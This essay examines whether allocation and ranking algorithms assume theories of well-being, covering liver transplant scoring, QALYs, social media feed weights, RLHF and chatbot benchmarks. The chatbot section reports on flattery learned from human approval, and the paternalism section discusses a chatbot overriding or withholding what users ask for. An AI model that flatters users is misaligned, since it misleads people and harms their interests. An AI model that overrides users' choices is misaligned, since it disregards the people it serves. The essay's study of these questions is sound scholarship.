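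Those predictions are open to question. The two age groups were equally ill by UKELD, the standard British measure of liver disease severity, with a median score of 56 in each. Two American and European measures showed no difference either. Measuring need by UKELD would therefore have given neither group priority over the other. Attia and colleagues also found that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even though their disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients would first have to become dangerously ill. They warn that biases in the waiting-list data may distort the predictions. One difficulty is that records of survival without a transplant end when a patient receives one, and doctors used to choose the patients who seemed to need one most.

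With invented lifetime figures, the order changes.

| Years of life | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 12 | 30 |
| Without one | 1 | 3 |
| Gained | 11 | 27 |

Need still favours the older patient, but utility and benefit now favour the younger one. A smaller gap would also reverse the result. The older patient's benefit over the first five years is 624 days greater, so the younger patient benefits more overall if her gain after the fifth year exceeds the older patient's by more than about 1.7 years.

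A designer could also discount distant years, as analysts of public projects do. At 3.5 per cent a year, a rate commonly used in British health economics, the older patient's gain is worth 8.7 years and the younger patient's 15.6. The older patient comes first only at rates above about 13.5 per cent. A five-year limit discounts much more harshly, since it counts the fifth year in full and the sixth not at all.

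The limit seems to have had a practical reason, since statisticians lacked data on longer survival when they developed the models in 2014. That explanation counts against the strong claim, because it doesn't require anyone to have believed that a young person's later years are worthless. It doesn't weaken the middle claim, because the limit still favours one age group over another.

Longer records would not settle what to do about age, because three different positions are compatible with the same survival curves. The economist Alan Williams argued in 1997 that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of life, so people who have not yet had one have a stronger claim to more. A 65-year-old may reply that she wants the rest of her life as much as anyone does. One could also count lifetime gains because more years are better than fewer, without relying on the idea of a fair innings.

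### What happened under the scheme

According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant aimed to gain more years of life from the livers it had and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Allen and colleagues report that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the list fell significantly, people lived longer after joining it, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. Allocation also shifted from younger to older patients, which evened out death rates across ages. A defender of the scheme can fairly say that older patients had been dying at a higher rate and that the score corrected this.

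Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, written by its statisticians in October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10 or 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score, because the service suspended the scheme for more than three months in 2020 due to the pandemic, and several centres closed for a time the following winter. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

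The designers also updated the formula's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, they set the weight on whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the models for people without cancer, although the factor was statistically significant.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) recorded concern about how many offers people with liver cancer were getting, and the service later adjusted the algorithm to help them.

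### The patients' objection and the review

A patient can be in great distress without being close to death. Seven patient groups made this point in an April 2025 joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), and asked the NHS to count quality of life, look more than five years ahead, reconsider the weight given to age and explain the calculation publicly. One patient had waited more than three years and could do little but nap on the sofa. "I wasn't living; I was existing," they wrote. Another had an itch so constant that she could hardly sleep and feared she would end up in a psychiatric ward.

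The groups accept that quality of life is hard to compare between people with different diseases. A liver service that measured it badly could give priority to whoever described their symptoms most vividly. But leaving quality of life out means treating a year of constant itching as equal to a year of health, so the disagreement is about what makes life go well.

The NHS review considered both need and age. PSC Support, which represents people with a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties, responded to a draft on 29 September 2025. As PSC Support's *NLOS* reports, the draft proposed:

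- a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to UKELD
- an end to the use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a way for patients to appeal against their priority
- a tool with which patients and doctors could calculate a score
- a single system for cancer, chronic disease and rarer conditions, with extra points for some diagnoses

The draft recognised that the risk of death does not fully capture need, and that there is no well-tested way to measure quality of life for this purpose. PSC Support welcomed the proposals but warned that a score based on need would be fair only with the extra factors. It also complained that the service had agreed earlier changes to the scheme but failed to carry them out for over five years.

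The review was complete by December 2025, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2025), the service's statisticians were still helping to work out which changes to make and to implement them. The new score was therefore still a plan at the end of 2025, and patients were still waiting under the old one.

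This supports the strong claim better than the bail or child protection tools do. The designers named rival ideas of fairness, discussed them and chose one, and seven years later a review proposed another. The score also defines benefit as extra days of life, a view many patients reject. But this does not show that the scheme ranks people's moral worth. It counts a day of life the same for every patient, and the service did not give less weight to people on whom the health system spends little, as the American hospitals that used spending as a proxy for need did.

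### Children and adult hearts

On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for adult hearts from the following week. Urgently ill children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. Few children become donors, but older children and teenagers can often use an adult's heart. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that young patients will often be at the top of the list and that the service expects child heart transplants to rise by a third.

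The old order shows how much a ranking can depend on categories. When an adult donor died of a brain injury, the service offered the heart to super-urgent and urgent adults before any child. A working group of doctors, patients, parents and statisticians examined this rule. The group reported in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) that 19 per cent of children listed as urgent between 2018 and 2023 had died within a year, compared with 12 per cent of adults.

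Giving children priority because they have a higher death rate is an argument from need. People could also defend the same rule by pointing to the years a child stands to gain, or to a special duty of adults to protect children. The working group thought the public might want children to come first where the law allowed it. Researchers could test this by asking people, as some have done for heart allocation in the United States. The group believed age could lawfully count if there was a clinical reason for it. But although it wanted to help children, it considered one proposal unfair because that proposal would have put urgent children ahead of super-urgent adults.

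One of the two children's centres proposed merging the adult and child lists and ranking urgent patients by waiting time. Hearts would then have travelled further and spent longer without a blood supply, which could have made more of them fail.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists combine length and quality of life in a standard measure, the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, death as 0, and a year in poorer health as something in between. One way to set these weights is to ask people how many years in full health they would accept in exchange for ten years with a given condition. If the answer is seven, the weight is 0.7. Respondents are usually members of the public, so the weights reflect how people imagine a condition more than how those who have it describe it.

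If a patient would live L₁ years at quality q₁ with treatment and L₀ years at quality q₀ without it, the gain is

q₁L₁ − q₀L₀

Suppose Ines has a severe itch and Jack has a failing liver. The figures are invented and cover five years.

| | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Years gained | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 4.5 years at 0.4 | 4.5 years at 0.9 | 0 | 4.05 − 1.80 = 2.25 |
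| Jack | 2 years at 0.6 | 4.5 years at 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.15 − 1.20 = 1.95 |

Jack gets the liver if the algorithm counts only survival, and Ines gets it if the algorithm counts QALYs. Many people will feel uneasy about letting Jack die to relieve an itch, even a terrible one. Others will think that people who feel this way don't understand what Ines is going through.

Disability raises a more serious objection. Kofi, who uses a wheelchair, and Lena, who does not, will both die soon without treatment, and each will live ten more years with it. If the public values a year in Kofi's condition at 0.7 of a year in full health, saving him gains 7 QALYs and saving Lena gains 10. An agency that maximises QALYs will save Lena. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in 1987, because Kofi is disabled and his disability also weakens his claim to stay alive.

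Peter Singer and colleagues replied in 1995 that people who did not know whether they would be Kofi or Lena would prefer the rule that produced more QALYs. If each of them would rather have ten years in full health than ten with a disability, they argued, it is rational to give a better chance to the person who would live in full health. This argument assumes that QALYs give the right weight to life with a disability. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that 54 per cent of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. If economists took their weights from disabled people instead, Kofi's weight would rise, but the new weights might also hide real losses, since people adapt to bad conditions as well as to harmless ones.

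Another reply is that health agencies mostly use QALYs to compare treatments for whole populations, so no official ever chooses between Kofi and Lena. That answers the objection in many cases, but not when nearly everyone who needs a drug has a lasting disability, because each extra year the drug gives them then counts for less.

If Kofi's years were given a weight of 1, saving his life would count for as much as saving Lena's, but a treatment that let him walk would add no value because his years would already have the highest possible weight. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, therefore publishes a second measure alongside the QALY. This measure, the "equal value of life years gained", counts every year that a treatment adds as about 0.85 for any patient, and still counts improvements in quality of life during years the patient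 would have lived anyway. Kofi and Lena both gain about 8.5. The drawback is that adding a year of good health scores no higher than adding a year of severe pain.

American law restricts QALYs more than British practice does. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars officials who negotiate Medicare drug prices from relying on research that gives less value to extending the life of someone who is old, disabled or terminally ill. Under a regulation that took effect in July 2024, organisations that receive federal health funding may not deny or limit services to disabled people by using a measure that discounts the value of extending their lives. The regulation does not mention QALYs, and researchers can still calculate them. In 2024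 the House of Representatives passed a broader ban for federal programmes, but it did not become law.

Defenders of QALYs can rightly say that the calculation measures how well a year goes and leaves everyone's moral worth equal. But when an agency uses the total to decide who will live, a lower estimate of Kofi's well-being has the same effect as a lower estimate of his worth, which is why the regulation treats this use as discrimination.

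The liver patients who want quality of life to count may not want lasting disability to lower a patient's score. In the formula, a low q₀ raises the score and a low q₁ lowers it. A score based on need could count how bad life is on the waiting list and ignore any disability that will remain after the transplant. Ines would then move up the list without Kofi moving down.

### Strict ranking and weighted shares

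After officials choose a measure, they still have to decide how to allocate places based on the scores. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways to do this. In a strict ranking, everyone in the highest category gets help before anyone in the next, and people in the category where the money runs out have equal chances. Hospital emergency departments work roughly like this. With weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the budget, as in some vaccine programmes. If there are B places, and category i has nᵢ people and weight wᵢ, each person in that category has a chance of wᵢB / (nᵢ Σⱼwⱼ), up to a maximum of 1, where Σⱼwⱼ is the sum of all the weights.

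Suppose the city sorts its 1,000 applicants for the support programme into high, medium and low need. Half live in the north and half in the south.

| Need | North | South | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 50 | 200 | 50% |
| Medium | 150 | 150 | 300 | 30% |
| Low | 200 | 300 | 500 | 20% |

The next table shows what share of each district's applicants can expect a place if the city funds 400 places, and if it cuts them to 100.

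| Method | Places | North | South | Gap in points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 400 | 50% | 30% | 20 | 1.7 |
| Strict ranking | 100 | 15% | 5% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Weighted shares | 400 | 48.4% | 31.6% | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| Weighted shares | 100 | 12.1% | 7.9% | 4.2 | 1.5 |

After the cut, the city could correctly report that its strict ranking had halved the gap between the districts, from 20 points to 10. A southerner could reply, just as correctly, that northerners used to be 1.7 times as likely to get help and are now three times as likely. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking this ratio can grow without limit as places become scarcer. If the city ranked people one by one and the ten neediest applicants all lived in the north, a cut to ten places would leave the south with none, even if the model stayed the same and people with the same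 score were treated alike.

They argue that strict ranking can therefore make people feel more unequal, even when it is efficient. Whether it is also less fair depends on why the districts differ. If the north has three times as many people in high need, a strict ranking does what the council wanted. Weighted shares would help fewer of these people. With 100 places, the strict ranking helps 100 people in high need, whereas weighted shares help 50 and give the other 50 places to people who need them less. The case for spreading the places is stronger if the scores are unreliable or reflect which district has more contact with the authorities.

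The liver scheme combines the two methods. Its computer assigns about 90 per cent of the livers that reach this stage to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, whom it ranks strictly by benefit. It randomly sets aside the other 10 per cent for people with rarer conditions, such as a severe itch, and ranks them by how long they have waited. Over seven and a half years, NHS Blood and Transplant counted 4,419 livers in the larger stream and 491 in the smaller. This avoids comparing Ines with Jack directly, but the 10 per cent share still reflects a judgement about how much claims like hers should count.

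Moon and Guha also object to treating the size of the budget as a given. Even the supply of organs depends partly on money and technique. In the year to March 2025, British donors whose hearts had stopped provided 727 livers, but surgeons transplanted only 309 of them, largely because a lack of blood might have damaged the rest. A procedure that restores blood flow to the organs before surgeons remove them could, if used more widely, allow about 150 more liver transplants a year, according to an estimate reported by NICE.

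## Do engagement and satisfaction metrics assume a theory of well-being?

Social media companies, like the liver service, have no good way to measure how well someone's life is going. The companies can see whether she clicks on a post, so they rank posts by how she is likely to respond to them.

### How a feed ranks posts

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the method at the core of most large platforms. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that a user will like a post, share it or comment on it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. In Facebook's version,

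score = a × (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ)

where each P is the probability of one kind of action, w is its weight, and a depends on how close the user is to the person who posted. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people set the weights.

The weights Facebook gave to different interactions became public in 2021, after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents. In January 2018 the company had reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company halved the total if the two people's only connection was belonging to the same group, and multiplied it by 0.3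 if they were strangers. In 2020 it cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 and announced that the "angry" emoji would have a weight of zero.

Suppose a user might see a friend's wedding photo or another friend's attack on a politician. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column applies only those two cuts.

| Action | Chance for the photo | Chance for the attack | Weight in 2018 | Weight after the cuts |
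|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| "Love" emoji | 10% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| "Angry" emoji | 0% | 4% | 5 | 0 |
| Significant comment | 2% | 4% | 30 | 30 |
| Reshare with text | 0% | 3% | 30 | 1.5 |

If every action counted as 1, the photo would score 0.42 and the attack 0.16. With the 2018 weights, the photo scores 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.40 and the attack scores 0.05 + 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.35, so the attack ranks first. After both cuts, the attack scores about 1.30 and the photo ranks first again. The cut to reshares alone would not have been enough, because the attack would still have scored about 1.50. Narayanan points out that comments kept a high weight in 2020, and that divisive posts reliably get comments.

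### What Facebook meant by "meaningful"

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change would improve users' well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site. Few companies have stated so plainly what they think makes life go well. The closeness multipliers fit his statement, so together they are some evidence for the strong claim.

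The documents also suggest a more ordinary motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz describes how it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, but also used experiments to predict how many new posts people would write if they received more likes or comments. Many respondents cared little about having their posts reshared, yet the team gave a reshare with text 30 points.

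Later decisions fit the commercial explanation better. In April 2020 a manager proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test the change but not to launch it if it substantially reduced the interactions metric. When staff were deciding whether an angry emoji should count as 0 or 0.5, they asked the communications department which figure would be easier to defend in public.

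The weights appear to have changed what people wrote. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties may like to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and a Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The magazine Reason adds that the "love" emoji had the same weight as the "angry" one, and that people used it 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry". So the formula rewarded strong feeling in general, and much of that was affection. But anger may be much more common in responses to political posts than these overall figures suggest.

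Facebook has since moved further from its stated purpose. By 2023 it was showing users more posts from people they did not know, and in January 2025 its parent company, Meta, said it would bring back more political content.

### Do clicks show what is good for people?

To believe that a feed like this is good for its users, one has to accept a desire theory of well-being and assume that their clicks show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Critics find this version of the theory crude because the formula counts whatever a person clicks on, while many desire theorists count what she would want if she were informed and had thought about it.

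A company need not believe any of this. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that platforms maximise session length and return visits because they can sell the attention to advertisers. A firm that wants only the advertising money has no theory of well-being, but it needs one if it defends the feed by saying that people get what is good for them.

That defence deserves to be taken seriously, because someone who tells a survey that she wants documentaries and then watches football every night may simply prefer football. A company that showed her documentaries instead would be claiming to know her better than she does. A formula can also count users' objections. Twitter published its formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains that it too added up weighted probabilities, some with negative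 weights. A predicted report to the moderators counted against a tweet 738 times as heavily as a predicted like counted for it.

White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, rejects the popular idea that feeds control their users. Psychologists no longer draw a clear division between attention we direct and attention that is grabbed, and targeted advertising mostly fails. One study found that about 8 per cent of users accounted for 85 per cent of clicks on advertisements. White still thinks feeds do harm, through something like value capture. The evidence about advertising is also limited, since a feed that fails to sell products could still keep users up late at night.

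### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self, and measures the user's benefit by what the considered self wants.

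While she is still interested, each item she views is worth v on average, and she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she remains interested. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self may keep her scrolling anyway, with probability p each time, and she gets nothing for the time she gives up. She therefore views 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, on average, and then p/(1 − p) that she does not:

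items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The next table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting, easy to leave | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Just as interesting, harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| Just as interesting, very hard to leave | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer, easy to leave | 0 | 0.947 | 19 | 19 |

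A platform that records only how long people stay cannot distinguish the last two rows, though one user gains 19 times as much as the other. If the platform keeps making its content harder to leave, sessions lengthen until p reaches 10/11, when the user views 20 items and gets no benefit. If p rises any further, her considered self will not open the app at all, and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. The platform in their model causes this harm because it misreads its users' behaviour while trying to make them happy.

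They do not conclude that everything hard to put down is bad. If more compelling content is also better, moderately compelling content can serve the user best. But the model assumes that the user's considered preferences are the right ones. Someone who plans to spend her evenings reading serious essays, but laughs at cat videos instead, might be better off watching the videos. The model therefore uses a more careful desire theory than the click-counting formula does, but it cannot show that a desire theory is correct.

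### Asking people what they want to see

Angry posts may spread widely because users choose to follow angry people, so their spread alone does not show that an algorithm is overriding anyone's considered wishes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tried to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices about whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

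The table shows the algorithm's effect compared with the latest tweets, in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
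| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, which supports its defenders a little. But they liked its choices of political tweets less, even though Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking kept people on the site longer. So time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

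Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the tweets they said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other. A feed that follows people's stated wishes may therefore show them more of the opinions they already hold. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to work with, and a platform with millions could perhaps find tweets from the other side that people would want to see.

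More recent experiments have used browser extensions to change what people see on X (formerly Twitter) and other platforms without needing the companies' permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. People felt warmer towards the other party when the extension moved hostile and antidemocratic posts down the feed, and colder when it moved them up. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the shift in feeling was about as large as three years of ordinary change in the United States.

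In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly gave people either the normal feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being did not measurably change.

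In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) report the most surprising result, that hiding rude and disrespectful posts worsened users' anxiety and depression. Their extension hid such posts from some of 664 users for six weeks. Those users' symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect. The users also became lonelier, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people than from celebrities and organisations. The harm probably arose because the rude posts often came from people they knew, or from their own political side, and hiding them cut users off from what those people were talking about.

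The sample is fairly small, and the measures are self-reported. But if the finding holds, a designer who wants less hostility would build a different feed from one who wants fewer symptoms of depression. That supports the middle claim and counts against assuming that a feed with less anger must be better for the reader.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbot companies do ask people what they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train a chatbot, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate model learns to give every answer a reward, r, that predicts their choices:

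probability that raters prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The company then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. If r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then in the ideal result each answer's probability is its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to shout at her sister. The original chatbot would take her side half the time and gently disagree the other half, and 80 per cent of raters prefer the answer that takes her side. The rewards for the two answers then differ by ln 4. With β = 0.5, the odds of taking her side become 4², or 16 to 1, so the trained chatbot takes her side 94 per cent of the time, even though only 80 per cent of raters preferred that answer.

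Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well for code or summaries, which people can judge at once, but badly for advice about life. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship but trusted the chatbot more. In a British trial with 2,302 participants, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that about three quarters of those who got personal advice from a chatbot followed it, but two or three weeks later they were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and the company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

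Anderson and colleagues therefore want companies to offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Their example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer on any one evening, but if she hears it for several weeks, it may help her put off facing the truth. A company could score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as offering comfort without agreeing. It could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, which would cost more. The most expensive option would be to ask people weeks later whether they had regrets, and train the chatbot towards conversations that left fewer.

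Regret is also a flawed target, because a chatbot could reduce it either by helping people choose well or by persuading them afterwards that they had. Other measures assume other theories of well-being. Anderson and colleagues say they are not committed to any one philosophical doctrine, but they suggest two existing questionnaires. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people judge their own lives, whereas the PERMA Profiler measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A contented hermit could score very high on the first but low on the relationships part of the second, so a chatbot trained to raise one score would give him different advice from a chatbot trained to raise the other.

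### Benchmarks for flourishing

Some organisations score chatbots on how well they support flourishing. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the American company Gloo introduced in 2025, tests a model with 1,229 questions, and other language models grade many of the answers. It covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith. The first six follow the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs a research programme on flourishing at Harvard. Gloo, which makes technology for churches, added faith. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100, and faith was among the weakest areas.

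The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, so a low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. A model with 80 in six areas and 20 in faith gets 80 × (20/80)^(1/7), or about 66. If faith were left out, it would get 80. An atheist could reasonably object that the missing 14 points have nothing to do with her flourishing. A believer could reply that leaving faith out isn't neutral either, because it treats religion as optional to a good life.

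HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, uses 800 scenarios and a different list. Its principles include respecting users' attention, protecting their dignity and strengthening their abilities. A chatbot that urged a lonely user to join a congregation might score well on one benchmark but not on the other.

These benchmarks are much better evidence for the strong claim than any feed is. Their makers wrote down an idea of flourishing that reasonable people dispute, and the choice of areas would be hard to explain without that idea. But they are tests, and a model embodies their idea of flourishing only if a company trains or selects it to do well on them.

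### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. A chatbot that withholds the comfort a user asks for because its makers have decided she needs a challenge looks like a clear case. This approach may also fail, since people tend to resist heavy-handed advice.

Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode themselves. They could ask for a concierge that does what it is told, a collaborator that thinks along with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues admit that some paternalism would remain, because defaults and labels still steer people.

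Consent is harder to interpret when a person changes her mind. Suppose she chooses the coach on Sunday to stop herself from texting a former partner, and on Friday night tells it to stop coaching and help her write the text. Anderson and colleagues would let her overrule it. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, argues that a system should not honour every later request to change its rules, using the story of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Both claim to respect her choice, but Chang's argument could justify holding her to the one she made on Sunday.

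Some help avoids the problem by changing a person's options rather than overruling their choice. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, describe a driver who prefers the first of three routes but confuses it with the second 10 per cent of the time. If a map offers her only the first and third, she always picks the first. She benefits even though the map ranks the third route above the second and she ranks them the other way round. But in this example one route is correct for her, and whoever shortens the list could just as easily remove it.

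### Should preferences be the target at all?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that better data about preferences would not solve the underlying problem. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, which a record of their choices leaves out. Two people may both prefer an answer that takes a woman's side in a dispute with her sister, one because it is kind and the other because he thinks it is true. If the sister turns out to have been right, only the first still has a reason to prefer it. A single reward also cannot represent someone who is unable to rank honesty and kindness in a particular case.

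They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would agree on. We judge doctors this way. A good doctor listens to what a patient wants, but she does not prescribe antibiotics for a cold just to get a higher rating from him.

A defender of preferences can answer that the objection applies only to hasty preferences. If the woman knew how the quarrel would end and had time to think, her preference might well take account of honesty and kindness. But nobody can observe that preference, so a company would have to estimate it, and the estimate would depend on what the company thinks a well-informed person would want. The approach then loses much of its appeal, which was that the user, not the company, decides what is good for her.

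Another reply is that standards for a role are as open to dispute as theories of well-being. Friends, therapists and priests would all handle the quarrel differently, and a general chatbot has no settled profession whose standards it could borrow. Raters at many companies already follow written guidelines, so their "preferences" partly reflect how well an answer meets somebody's standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, since they do not want designers to ignore what people prefer. They see a user's approval as evidence of whether the chatbot is doing its job well, just as a patient's complaint is evidence about a doctor.

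## Is a written objective better than an official's unwritten judgement?

If the city's housing officers chose the 100 people without a formula, they would still need some idea of who should get help. One officer might favour families and another people who seem likely to keep a job, and the council might never find out. Defenders of written objectives argue that contested values affect the outcome either way, and that outsiders can read, test and change them only when somebody has written them down.

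### The argument from explicitness

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination in hiring, college admissions and bail can be easier to investigate when software is involved. An employer who turns away women can lie about his reasons, or may not know them, because people often explain their choices only after making them. With software, one program, the "trainer", uses past data and an objective to produce a second program, the "screener", which scores applicants. Reading the screener's code may not reveal how it will behave, but an investigator can change one detail of an application and run it again. She can also check which outcome the designers chose to predict, and from which data. If women get lower scores, she can try to separate the effect of those choices from differences between men and women that existed before they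 applied.

The city's critics could likewise rerun its ranking with a lower weight on eviction and list everyone who gains or loses a place. A housing officer can't reliably reassess 1,000 files while giving eviction less weight.

An explicit objective also lets an institution measure the trade-offs between its aims. A college that wants more minority students and higher first-year grades can calculate how much of one it would give up for the other. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a model may be fairer if its data include race. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for Black pupils than for equally good white ones. Black pupils will then do better at college than their letters suggest, and a model can correct for this only if it has data on race.

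All this depends on designers keeping the data, the objective and the program, and letting investigators examine them. Without rules requiring this, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. For example, outsiders were able to retrain the Allegheny tool with its old jail records left out only because they had obtained the county's data.

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, agree that making objectives explicit can expose hidden trade-offs. But Coyle, an economist, also sees a political drawback. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, she argues that politicians often compromise by leaving their aims vague. They can agree on who qualifies for an emergency business loan without deciding whether the scheme exists to save jobs or to get the money back. People who disagree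 about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A learning algorithm needs a stated aim, so using the algorithm forces such disagreements into the open.

Coyle's examples also show that people can write down a rule without agreeing on its purpose. The council's members could vote for different reasons to give a place to every family with two court notices and a child under five. They would have to agree on an outcome only if they wanted software to find the rule for them. Her objection therefore applies to learned models more than to written rules in general.

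### Formulas against experts

Being able to inspect a formula would be little comfort if it made worse decisions than an expert. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same things, such as who would do well in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate.

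Later reviews found that formulas had a smaller and less uniform advantage over experts than Meehl's tally might suggest. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts did so in 6 to 16 per cent. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues put the average advantage of formulas at 13 per cent. One reason formulas do better is that they always give the same answer for the same file, whereas an expert's judgement of it may change from one day to another.

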